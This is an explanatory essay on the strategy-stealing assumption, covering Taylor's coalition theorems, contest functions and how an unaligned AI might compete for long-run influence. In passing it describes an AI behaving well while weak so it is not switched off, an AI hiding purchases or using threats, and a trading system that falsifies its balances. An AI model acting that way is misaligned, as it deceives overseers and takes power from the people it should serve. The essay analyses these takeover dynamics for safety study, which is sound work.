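# Whether groups holding most resources can secure most of the future alongside unaligned AI

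## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Suppose that people, together with AI systems that do what those people want, hold 99% of the world's resources, and that AI systems with other goals hold the remaining 1%. According to one argument in AI safety, the majority can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. If the majority divides into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems with other goals and each as effective at gaining influence, there are 100 equal parties, and each should expect a hundredth of the total influence.

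An "expected" share here is the statistical average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A guaranteed 99% share therefore counts the same as a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people would not be indifferent between the two, but the claim is compatible with the majority getting either one.

Paul Christiano put the argument in this form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He took the symmetry step from a theorem Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which guarantees large coalitions in certain symmetric games a share roughly proportional to their size. Christiano's contribution was to name the premise that extends the theorem to the real world. The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans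 has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence.

He offers no proof of the assumption but judges it "plausible enough" to serve as a default. He lists eleven ways it could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were and then study the failures. He adds that someone who found enough failures might stop treating it as a default, so it matters how serious they are.

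### Terms

Aligned actors are people and the AI systems that do what those people want, such as a hospital's staff and a planning system that pursues the hospital's aims and leaves the staff in charge. An unaligned AI pursues goals that the people affected by it don't share. This can happen by accident, as when a firm trains a trading system to raise the balance on its accounts and the system learns to falsify the balance. It can also happen by design, as when a terrorist group builds a system to wreck power grids. That system may obey its makers perfectly, but it is still unaligned for everyone who relies on the grids.

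Resources are whatever gives lasting power: compute (the processors that AI runs on), capital, energy, land, weapons, and the labour of people and AI. A coalition with more than half of the total has a resource majority. One with 60% of the world's chips, power stations and armed forces would clearly qualify. It is harder to judge a coalition that has much of one resource and little of another, because adding up chips and farmland requires an exchange rate, and the right rate depends on what will matter later. A coalition with 90% of the farmland and 10% of the advanced chips might have a majority at today's prices but a minority if chips turn out to matter far more than farmland.

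Flexible influence is power over the future that its holder can decide how to use later. A country with a stock of fuel and a launch site has flexible influence. If it burns the fuel to put a giant statue into orbit, it has still shaped the future, but it can no longer use the fuel for anything else. Christiano builds flexibility into the assumption because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have that uncertainty and can start at once.

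In a multipolar world, several actors hold significant power and none can dictate to the rest. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) to expect, contrasts this with a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future. The great powers of 1910 are a historical example of a multipolar world. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) observes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that any one of them could have overrun most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

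A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. For a sense of scale, Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the rest of the world combined.

Finally, continuous takeoff is AI progress without a sudden jump that puts one system far ahead of all others. It can still be fast. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano pictures it as the Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times, so thirty years of industrial change would take between four months and three years.

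### Why a sudden lead would void the claim

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) describes a hard takeoff, the opposite of a continuous one, as an AI growing to superhuman intelligence and moving beyond human control within a relatively short time. In that case, today's shares of resources would be almost useless for predicting shares of the future. A system might begin with a thousandth of the world's chips and, a few weeks later, have abilities that no other party can match. The parties would then no longer be in symmetric positions, because the 99 groups would lack the abilities needed to do what the system does.

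The claim is about a multipolar world with continuous takeoff, where developers have mostly solved alignment but somebody still creates an unaligned system, accidentally or on purpose. Rohin Shah described this world in a comment on Christiano's post, as one in which a 99-to-1 split made sense to him. In the scenarios he usually worries about, developers fail to solve alignment and deploy their systems anyway, and he would expect unaligned AI to take most of the resources.

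Continuous takeoff does not rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo argued that even on Christiano's view, there is a 30% or greater chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, gets the ability to take over. He reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough for world conquest in the industrial era, so if everything moves ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today. A leading project that keeps its discoveries secret while using those that others publish will pull further ahead.

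He later corrected a mistake in this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart get farther apart in distance as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, which its rivals can also read, its lead in time shrinks dramatically as overall progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

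The correction helps the 99% claim, since an AI with 1% of the resources would presumably depend heavily on public ideas, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get a decisive advantage. Christiano, whom he quotes, agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war. Initial resource shares also don't show whether a small entity will gain control of a larger one, which Kokotajlo pointed out often happens. His example was a company, already controlled by AIs that it built or bought, taking over a government through lobbying and activism.

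### Where the name comes from

John Nash devised the original strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s for the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. If the second player had a strategy that always wins, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy ever required the cell where the ignored stone already sits, she would place another stone anywhere and ignore that one instead. Because an extra stone never hurts in Hex, she would also be sure to win. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have such a strategy. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the argument can't be used to find it.

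In this proof, the first player uses a strategy that her opponent could have used, without watching or imitating him. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, took "stealing" to mean literal copying and suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would not need to observe the unaligned one, because it would run whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan.

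Nash's argument does not apply directly to the contest over the future. It needs two players who take turns, identical options for both, and a guarantee that an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. The last condition fails even in chess, where a player can be in a position that every available move makes worse. It also fails in world affairs, where a state may do better by not testing a weapon or not publishing a discovery. The real contest also has many parties acting at once, and they may split the prize, whereas a Hex player either wins or loses. Taylor's theorem fits these features better, since it covers any number of players who act simultaneously and divide a fixed total. The symmetry argument from Hex still applies. If one side has a good plan and the other side has the same options, the other side has a good plan too.

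### Christiano's case for the assumption

Christiano explains why one might expect the real world to be symmetric in this way by starting from a crude picture. In this picture, the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and which outcomes are physically achievable.

He sets aside the second, what is achievable in the very long run, because it depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet affect. The obvious exception is that a civilization that colonizes space sooner will reach more resources. But astronomical events take billions of years, and present decisions shift the date of colonization by decades, so the effect is tiny: fifty years is one part in twenty million of a billion years.

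He also expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, meaning outcomes that no change could improve in every group's view. If such a change were available, every group would want to make it. Which efficient outcome they reach depends on whose preferences have the most weight. Present decisions therefore matter mainly by shifting those weights or by causing extinction.

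The claim is about resources because controlling them is one of the main ways in which preferences get weight today, and because plans for gathering them seem the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do to make money, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Some strategies work by helping like-minded people rather than oneself, and these can be copied only by somebody whose values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy them from a minority, but not vice versa.

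Christiano gives his own counterexample, a parliament whose obscure rules allow a clever manoeuvre that favours one set of values. People with different values cannot copy the manoeuvre. At most, they can keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough for the assumption to hold.

The step about efficient outcomes looks weakest. Christiano himself calls it "not obvious", because bargaining can break down. Wei Dai objected that it amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it could be hard, especially across cosmic distances. If he is right, the parties may waste or destroy part of what they are dividing, so the total is no longer fixed and the outcome depends on more than the weights. The clause about extinction has a similar effect, because a party that can cause extinction has bargaining power that its share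 of resources doesn't reflect.

### Keeping a share and getting a good future

In the discussion below the post Wei Dai noticed that people, himself and Christiano included, were using one phrase for two different claims. The narrow claim is the one Christiano defined: aligned actors can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of the same size. The broader one adds that gaining this influence leads to an acceptable future. (Dai spotted a further use, for the research goal of making the assumption true, and Christiano agreed that this goal deserved a name of its own.)

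The narrow claim can hold while the broader one fails, because people could keep 99% of the influence and use it badly. Christiano said he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long term, and particularly about people handing their resources to some unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Dai suspected that some consequential decisions may have to come early, before a civilization has done much computing, so a long race for resources could use up the time needed to make them well. Lukas Finnveden thought this applied only to thinking about a few special questions, such as how to bargain with other civilizations, and that working out better cooling for hardware, for example, would do no damage.

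Even if people choose wisely, 99% of the influence yields 99% of the possible value only for someone who thinks the future gets better in direct proportion to the resources spent well. Someone who also cares what happens in the other 1% loses more than a hundredth of the value if the unaligned AI fills its share with suffering. Christiano mentions such "meddling preferences" as one reason the parties may not run their own shares of the universe in peace.

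### What a reader has to check

Finnveden sorted most of Christiano's eleven failures into three groups: some goals are intrinsically easier to gather influence for than others, the real contest does not have a fixed total, and people want things besides long-term influence. Those worries, together with the gap between Taylor's theorem and the world, leave a list of things to settle before accepting the 99% figure:

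1. What the theorem proves about a majority that divides into groups the size of its rival, and how closely the world has to resemble the game in the proof.
2. Whether the majority should divide at all, given that a large coalition can sometimes just stop a minority.
3. Whether aligned actors can really copy what an unaligned AI does, including plans that people would find hard to understand or unacceptable to carry out.
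4. Whether a majority today remains one while economies and AI capabilities grow, perhaps faster for some holders than for others.
5. How much an unaligned AI can gain from threats and first strikes against an opponent that has to keep people alive.
6. Whether a race for unclaimed resources in space would burn up much of what the racers are trying to win.

The answers matter most when an unaligned system appears in a world that aligned actors mostly control. This could happen if a developer loses control of a system, its owners wrongly believe it is aligned, or somebody releases it to do harm.

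## Dividing the majority into groups the size of the rival

The theorem behind the 99% figure is about a game that Taylor considers in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In it, $n$ equal players simultaneously pick actions from the same menu, and the actions together determine how the players split a prize. In the application to AI, each player represents an equal share of the world's resources. With 100 players, the unaligned AI is one player and the aligned actors are the other 99.

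The split may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. Taylor's example comes from an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. In it, the sun will turn green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and people have to decide now whether to buy solar panels that absorb green or blue light.

Write $x$ for the unknown fact, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the actions, and $s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for the share that player $i$ gets. Taylor calls the game a symmetric unit-sum game if it meets these conditions:

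- No share is negative: $s_i \ge 0$.
- The shares always add up to one: $\sum_i s_i = 1$.
- Only the actions matter, not who takes them. If two players swap actions, they swap shares, and nobody else's share changes.

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over combinations of its members' actions, so members can coordinate even when they randomize, for instance by all acting on the result of one coin toss. Different coalitions randomize independently. The theorems are about a coalition's expected share for a given $x$, averaged over the randomness in all the coalitions' policies.

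### The proof that copying works

Christiano relies on Theorem 2 in Taylor's post. Let $k$ be a whole number greater than one, and suppose a coalition contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players. For any policies the other players adopt, the coalition has a policy that gets it an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever $x$ turns out to be. Setting $k=100$ gives the 99% claim.

The proof treats everyone outside the majority as one rival with $m$ players and a policy $\pi$. If the majority has $M$ players, the condition $M/(M+m) \ge (k-1)/k$ rearranges to $M \ge (k-1)m$, so the majority can form $k-1$ groups of $m$ players each. Each group draws its actions from $\pi$, separately from the other groups. Any players left over can act however they like.

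There are now $k$ groups of equal size, counting the rival, and all of them have drawn from the same distribution. If the rival changed places with any other group, every pattern of actions would be as likely as before. Since shares depend only on actions, all $k$ groups have the same expected total, $R$. No share is negative and all the shares add up to one, so $kR \le 1$ and the rival can expect at most $1/k$. The majority can expect everything else, which is at least $(k-1)/k$.

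The groups have to make their random choices independently. Suppose three players, one of them the rival, each choose red or blue. Whoever picks the less popular colour takes the prize, and if all three agree, each gets a third. The rival chooses by tossing a coin. If the other two each toss their own coin, all three are in the same position, so the rival expects a third of the prize. If the other two both follow a single coin toss, the rival takes everything half the time and gets a third otherwise, so it expects two thirds.

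The same reasoning limits the rival even if much of the majority chooses badly. If $g$ groups copy the rival, and everyone else acts independently of the rival and those groups, then $g+1$ groups are in the same position and the rival's expected share is at most $1/(g+1)$. If the rival has 1% of the players, 49 copying groups are enough to hold its expected share to at most 2%, however badly the other 50 groups choose.

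### When a majority can take nearly everything

Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that in some games a majority can get a share much larger than its fraction of the players. For any number of players and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half of the players can get an expected share of at least $1-\epsilon$.

In her example, each of $n$ players names a number from 1 to $k$. The most popular number wins, with ties going to the lower number, and the players who named it split the prize equally. A majority picks a number at random and all its members name it, so its number always wins. An outsider has one chance in $k$ of naming the same number, and an outsider who does gets less than $2/n$ of the prize, because more than half of the players share it. There are fewer than $n/2$ outsiders, so together they expect less than $1/k$ of the prize,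 which can be made as small as one likes by increasing $k$.

With five players, a coalition of three and 100 numbers, the two outsiders do best by naming different numbers. This gives them a 2% chance that one of them names the winning number and splits the prize four ways with the coalition. Their combined expected share is 0.5% of the prize, although they are 40% of the players.

No policy can therefore guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game, so Taylor looked for general strategies only for majorities. The theorem shows that a majority can take almost everything in one game, a contest to name the popular number. The world may not resemble that contest, so the theorem doesn't show that real majorities can do the same. Together, the two theorems imply that a rival with 1% of the players can expect between almost nothing and 1% against a majority that replies well,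 depending on how much the game rewards a majority for acting as one.

### Why spying does not break the copying proof

In the number game, the coalition has to keep its number secret. If the two outsiders learn the number in time, they name it too, all five players share the prize, and the outsiders get 40% instead of the half a percent they had expected. Taylor thought such leaks likely, since it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. Most of the world's AI systems would likewise find it hard to keep a shared secret from the rest.

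In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) examine how much communication matters to a coalition in symmetric games where all the other players ally against one. They distinguish the game's value at the equilibrium where all players use the same strategy, its value when the allies communicate only partially, and its value when they communicate fully. A coalition that can't safely share its coin tosses may therefore get less than one that can.

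Theorem 2 avoids the problem because the majority as a whole never needs a shared secret. Players coordinate only within groups the size of the rival, and they need no more shared randomness than the rival's members have. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources can keep its internal plans private, a group of aligned actors with 1% can presumably do so too.

The rival also gains nothing from learning that the others will copy it, because the bound holds for every policy it might choose, including one chosen with that knowledge. It does gain if it sees what the groups have drawn before it acts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player gains nothing from knowing that an opponent throws at random, but can win every round by seeing the opponent's hand first. Taylor's proof rules this out by assuming that everyone acts at once, which may not be true of real rivals.

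### Why a majority can fall short of its size

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, first thought that Theorem 2 might not show much. Subtracting $1/n$ from each player's share makes the game zero-sum, and the theorem then seems to mean only that a majority can always avoid losing. Taylor agreed that it guaranteed only a share in proportion to size and called this unsurprising. Armstrong then realised that he had been wrong, because a majority can lose, in the sense of being unable to get even its proportional share.

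His counterexample, in a form that another commenter simplified, has five players who each choose red or blue. The players on the less popular colour split the prize equally. (If everyone chooses the same colour, each gets a fifth.) Two of the players form a coalition, and one of them chooses red while the other chooses blue. The other three players form the majority coalition and have these options:

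- All three choose the same colour, say blue. There are four players on blue and one on red, and the one on red belongs to the pair. The pair gets everything.
- Two choose blue and one chooses red. There are three players on blue and two on red, and the two on red, one from each coalition, get half each.
- Two choose red and one chooses blue. The coalitions again get half each.

So three players out of five, 60% of the total, cannot get more than 50%, even if they watch the other two choose first.

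Two of the three players can copy what the pair does, and then the pair and its copy get half each. The third player makes whichever colour she chooses the more popular one, so she gets nothing. The coalition of three is at a disadvantage because it doesn't divide into pairs, not because it is a majority. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four that puts two players on each colour gets at least two thirds against the other three.

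The example generalises to a majority of size $M$ and a rival of size $m$. Let $q$ be $M/m$ rounded down. Suppose the game has $m$ colours, and the players on the least popular colour, or on all such colours if there is a tie, split the prize equally. The rival puts one player on each colour. However the majority spreads its players, some colour gets at most $q$ of them. The least popular colour therefore has one rival player and $t \le q$ majority players, so the majority's share of the prize is $t/(t+1)$, which is at most $q/(q+1)$. Ties don't change this share, because every tied colour has the same mix of players.

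Theorem 2 with $k=q+1$ guarantees the majority exactly $q/(q+1)$. As Armstrong observed, this makes the bound sharp, because in some symmetric games a majority can get this much and no more. He pointed out that coalitions arbitrarily close to two thirds of the players can be limited to half of the value. For example, 199 players against 100 are 66.6% of the total but are guaranteed only 50%. With one more player, the majority is twice the rival's size, and its guarantee rises to 66.7%.

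| Rival's part of the players | Majority's part | Whole groups of the rival's size ($q$) | Guaranteed expected share, $q/(q+1)$ | Shortfall from proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 99% | none |
| 30% | 70% | 2 | 66.7% | 3.3 points |
| 40% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

The figures in the table come from putting the three percentages into the formula that follows from Taylor's and Armstrong's two results. Neither Taylor nor Armstrong gives these figures.

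The shortfall is always less than $1/((q+1)(q+2))$. This bound is a sixth of the prize when the rival fits into the majority once, and about 0.01% of the prize when it fits 99 times. Armstrong's result is therefore a serious problem for a coalition with a slim majority but almost irrelevant to one with 99%, provided that the 99% actually divides into 99 groups like the rival.

### What the proof needs from the world

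First, the majority needs to know the rival's policy, or at least enough to copy it. Theorem 2 shows that the majority has a good reply to each policy, which is weaker than showing that one plan is good against all of them. If the majority knew $x$, the difference wouldn't matter. When there are finitely many actions, von Neumann's minimax theorem, a standard result about two-sided contests over a fixed total, implies that a single policy can guarantee as much as the good replies do.

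When $x$ is unknown, copying lets the majority keep its relative power, which it couldn't easily do otherwise. In an example from Taylor's earlier post, the sun will turn either green or blue, and 60% of the solar panels that people buy absorb green light. An AI that doesn't know what its user believes about the sun spends 60% of its panel budget on green and 40% on blue, so it generates the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. It would do better with a well-founded view about the sun, but it is no worse off than before. The AI only needs to estimate what its competitors believe, judging by how they act, rather than the sun's future colour. Taylor suggests that the same approach would work for deciding how much weight to put on the distant future and which parts of the universe to colonise.

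A rival that has better information and hides its purchases can beat this strategy. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of all panels learns that the sun will turn blue and secretly buys only blue panels. The majority doesn't know this and splits its 99% evenly between the two colors. When the sun turns blue, the AI owns 1 of every 50.5 working panels, or about 2%. Its share has nearly doubled because the majority couldn't see what it was buying.

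Symmetry requires each group to match the rival in the kinds of resources it holds as well as in their total value. Suppose the unaligned AI's 1% of world resources consists entirely of advanced chips and amounts to 10% of all such chips. The remaining chips are enough for only nine more groups like it. If the AI's strategy depends on having that many chips, copying the strategy limits the AI to a tenth of the future rather than a hundredth.

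Taylor's definition also leaves out actions aimed at a particular player. Imagine five people who each name a partner, after which anyone without a mutual match pays everyone else. The game is fair in the ordinary sense because no player has an advantage. But it fails the definition because when two players swap actions, the other players' votes still name the same people. *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) gives a simpler example, Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The game is fair, but swapping the two players changes who wins. Ham deals with such games by allowing the actions to change labels when the players change places.

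Taylor's proof doesn't carry over directly to those wider games. If the rival plans to attack one particular group, that group can't copy the plan by attacking itself. The other groups could copy it literally, but that would help the rival destroy a group on their own side.

There is also a slip in the formula that Taylor prints for symmetry. For any reshuffling $p$ of the players, it requires

$$s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=s_{p(i)}(x,a_{p(1)},\dots,a_{p(n)}).$$

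This version appears in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Ham proves that with three or more players, it forces all players to have equal payoffs in each outcome. In a unit-sum game, each player would then get $1/n$ whatever anybody did, and Theorem 2 would be true but pointless. The formula is wrong because it doesn't move each action along with the player who took it. The correct version has $a_{p^{-1}(1)},\dots,a_{p^{-1}(n)}$ on the right, where $p^{-1}$ is the reshuffling that undoes $p$. Taylor's proofs use symmetry in this intended sense, so the error doesn't affect them.

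The argument also requires the shares to add up to one. If somebody can destroy part of the prize, each copying group still expects as much as the rival does, but all of them may expect very little, which is why threats can work.

Taylor herself raised the problem that groups start from different positions. In the model, an action has the same effect whoever takes it. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on where a group is and what it already has. A company with a data centre beside a large dam may do well by signing a long contract for the dam's electricity. A company in a desert can't copy that contract, but it might copy the underlying rule of locking in the cheapest nearby power before others do.

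Taylor therefore proposes to read the actions as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy". This reading makes the symmetry condition much more plausible but copying harder. An observer sees the contract and has to infer the rule behind it, and several rules could have produced the same contract. Taylor says it is not obvious how to do this and leaves it for further thought. This seems the hardest of the proof's requirements to check, since even knowing every move an unaligned AI has made would not be enough to identify its rule.

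### Expected shares and secured shares

All these results, like the claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, are about averages. They don't show whether a majority can reliably keep most of the future, since an average share of 99% is compatible with a 1% chance of losing everything.

Theorem 2 removes one source of risk. It holds for every possible $x$, so a copying majority's good average can't come from doing very well under a green sun and terribly under a blue one. If the rival doesn't randomise, the majority's share doesn't depend on chance at all. Every group takes the same actions as the rival, and the rules give equal shares to equal actions, so each group gets exactly what the rival gets.

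Randomising brings back the risk of getting nothing. In the game with three players and two colours, suppose each player picks a colour by tossing their own coin. The two players in the majority together expect two thirds of the prize, as the theorem guarantees. But a quarter of the time they both pick one colour and the rival picks the other, and then they get nothing.

In a war or a race with a single winner, luck decides which of two sides with the same resources and the same plan gets everything. The model can describe such a contest only if $s_i$ stands for player $i$'s chance of winning everything. The theorem still holds, but the 99% is now a probability, so the majority has a one in a hundred chance of ending up with nothing. In the worst case, that chance rises to one in three against a rival with 30% of the players, and to one in two against a rival with 40%.

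How much this matters depends on what the majority wants. Some people would be nearly as happy with half of the reachable universe as with all of it. They would barely mind a certain loss of 1%, but a 1% chance of losing everything would lower the value they can expect by 1%.

The risk also adds up if unaligned systems keep appearing. Suppose fifty arrive one after another, each holding 1% of the resources. If the majority gives up 1% of what it has each time, it ends with about 60%. If each arrival instead leads to a contest for everything, which the majority has a 1% chance of losing, it has about a 60% chance of keeping everything and a 40% chance of losing everything.

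Parties who dislike this kind of gamble could agree in advance to divide the prize according to their odds. An unaligned AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount would lose nothing by accepting a certain 1% instead of a 1% chance of everything. Both sides would need a way to enforce the agreement, though, and Taylor's model doesn't include one.

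## Choosing between separate groups and a single bloc

In Taylor's model, the majority can guarantee itself at least 99% by dividing into 99 groups that copy the rival. Her number game showed that a majority can sometimes get much more by acting as one. Whether it should try depends on whether 99 units of resources would achieve more or less under one command than separately.

### What size is worth

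Economists describe this with a contest function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its share of a prize. In the standard version, a contestant with resources $C_i$ gets

$$p_i=\frac{C_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j C_j^{\,a}},$$

where the sum runs over all contestants and the exponent $a$ determines how much size counts. If $a=1$, every unit of resources works like a lottery ticket. If $a=2$, a contestant twice as large as another has four times the weight. If $a=0.5$, it has only 1.4 times the weight.

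The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking (spending money to win a favour such as a licence). Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, extended the idea to wars, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. He noted that $p_i$ can be either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it.

Suppose the majority has 99 units and the rival has one. If the majority forms a single bloc and $a=0.5$, its weight is the square root of 99, or 9.95. The rival's weight is 1, so it gets 1/10.95 of the prize, or 9.1%. If $a=2$, the bloc's weight is 9,801 and the rival gets 0.01%. If the majority instead enters as 99 separate contestants with one unit each, every contestant has a weight of 1 for any value of $a$, so the rival gets 1%.

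| How the majority organises its 99 units | Rival's share, $a=0.5$ | Rival's share, $a=1$ | Rival's share, $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 groups of 9.9 units | 3.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99 groups of 1 unit | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 9,900 groups of 0.01 units | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

If a majority with $R$ units splits into $g$ equal groups, their combined weight is $g(R/g)^a = g^{1-a}R^a$. That weight grows with the number of groups when $a$ is below one and shrinks when $a$ is above one. The majority should therefore divide when returns to size are diminishing and pool its resources when they are increasing.

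"Returns" here means returns in weight. Returns in share differ, because once a side is larger than its opponent, each extra unit adds less to its share than the one before. Hirshleifer's formula for the turning point implies that with $a=2$, these gains start to shrink once a side is 58% of its opponent's size, but this doesn't give a majority a reason to divide.

The bottom row of the table suggests that with $a=0.5$ the majority should split into groups much smaller than its rival. But the rival can split too, and if it divides its one unit into 100 pieces, all the contestants are the same size again and its share goes back to 1%. Splitting also has a practical limit, because a group with too few chips can't train an advanced AI system.

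For a very large majority, dividing into groups of the rival's size is the cautious choice. The majority may not know whether $a$ is 0.5 or 2. Pooling would gain it about one percentage point if $a$ is 2 but lose it about eight if $a$ is 0.5, so pooling is better on average only if the majority is at least 89% sure that $a$ is 2.

Pooling helps more when unaligned systems keep appearing. Over fifty successive contests for everything, a single bloc with $a=2$ would have about a 0.5% chance of losing, compared with about 40% for separate groups. Pooling also helps more when the majority is slim. With $a=2$, a bloc with 60% of the resources gets 69% of the prize, although copying guarantees it only 50%.

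### What is known about the exponent

This formula has a theoretical justification. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews ways to derive it, including from a set of axioms that Skaperdas published in 1996. Under the key axiom, the outcome between any two contestants depends only on what those two commit, and not on any third party. Adding the requirement that doubling everybody's resources changes nothing gives the power formula.

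The axiom about third parties is doubtful here. In the formula, the 99 separate groups compete with one another as hard as with the AI. Groups of people who left one another alone and resisted only the AI would already be acting partly as a bloc. Jia and colleagues also report that, according to some empirical research, the axiom fails in many real contests.

In theory, the exponent for research and business should be about one. Jia and colleagues describe a model by the economists Baye and Hoppe in which firms pay for independent trials and the firm with the best idea wins. Every trial has the same chance of producing the winning idea, so a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the number of trials it runs, and the exponent $a$ is exactly 1. In a patent race, where the first firm to finish wins, the same kind of model gives an exponent of at most 1, because extra spending speeds up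 the work by less and less. Groups would gain nothing by forming a bloc in such contests and might do worse. But the model assumes that small firms can buy trials at the same price as large ones. If one useful experiment takes a tenth of the world's advanced chips, a group with a hundredth of them can't run it, and size gives a much larger advantage.

War seems to favour size more strongly, though the best-known theory is a poor guide to how much. Frederick Lanchester's equations, published in 1916, describe how two forces wear each other down. Under his square law, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it, and a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Under his linear law, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire, and linear laws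 to ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire. Exponents between 1 and 2 are also possible, and *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) traces a value of 1.5 to the early writer Osipov.

If a force of 99 fights a force of 1 with equally good weapons until the smaller force is destroyed, the larger force loses 1 unit under the linear law, 0.07 with Osipov's exponent and 0.005 under the square law. Lanchester's exponents determine these losses, but the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins. As Hirshleifer points out, this corresponds to an infinite $a$ in the contest function. The square law is therefore not evidence that $a=2$.

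Real battles also don't follow Lanchester's laws well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, none of which could establish the square law or, really, the linear one. The institute had compiled all the data sets, but it says other people ran eight of the tests without its knowledge. One of the nine, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), found that many versions of the equations fit the daily records of those battles about equally well and that none of the basic laws fits particularly well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects both the linear and the square law.

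An older regression by an analyst named Willard gave an even stranger result, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). Willard expected an exponent between 0 and 1 if battles were a mixture of the two laws, but he got values between −0.27 and −0.87, mostly around −0.5. In his formula, −0.5 means that an army four times as large as its enemy suffers twice as many casualties, if the two are otherwise equal. That is still a smaller fraction of the larger army, but the square law predicts that the larger army would suffer fewer casualties than its enemy.

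Hirshleifer thought that military success might depend on the difference between two forces rather than their ratio. His alternative formula replaces the weight $C_i^{\,a}$ with $e^{kC_i}$, where $k$ is a constant, so an extra battalion matters most when the two sides are nearly equal. He cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War whose curves have roughly this shape. With $k=0.04$, a value he uses in his examples, a rival with one unit gets 1.9% against a bloc of 99 units and 1% against 99 separate groups with one unit each. Pooling is better for the 99 groups only when $k$ is above about 0.047. These figures need some caution because the formula gives weight even to contestants with no resources, so a side can increase its total share just by adding such contestants.

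Hwang, who estimated contest functions from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, writes that there is no consensus about which form is more plausible. This is partly because researchers can't observe effort directly, and effort changes with the score. When Jia fitted contest functions to professional basketball, he dropped every game in which one team led by twenty points after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players at that stage.

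Nobody has measured an exponent that would apply to a contest over the long-run future, and a single exponent may not fit all of it. The majority could use different structures for different purposes. It could keep its research groups separate, since the theory suggests that size brings little advantage there, and pool its forces for defence, where numbers probably matter more.

### Stopping the rival outright

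Christiano points out that a majority may not need to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of resources runs on rented chips in a dozen data centres. If the authorities find it and the owners cut the power, the AI loses that 1%, and nobody has to work out its strategy. In the contest function, this amounts to a very high exponent.

Wei Dai mentioned a related option in the discussion below *The strategy-stealing assumption*. If copying turned out to be too hard, or didn't lead to a good future, he thought it would make more sense to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either by getting world governments to stop them or by gaining a large enough advantage to take over the world.

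The majority can stop a rival only if it knows the rival exists. A system that behaves well while it is weak gives nobody a reason to switch it off, and a mistaken alarm could shut down a hospital's planning system. A group can, however, copy a good way of making money without knowing whether its inventor is dangerous.

The majority also needs its members to refuse profitable deals. Tom Davidson discusses a similar difficulty in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A government that wanted to keep its technology from spreading would have to block many sales by its own companies, which compete for foreign customers. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could likewise offer good terms to data centre owners, and it would have somewhere to run even if only one of them accepted.

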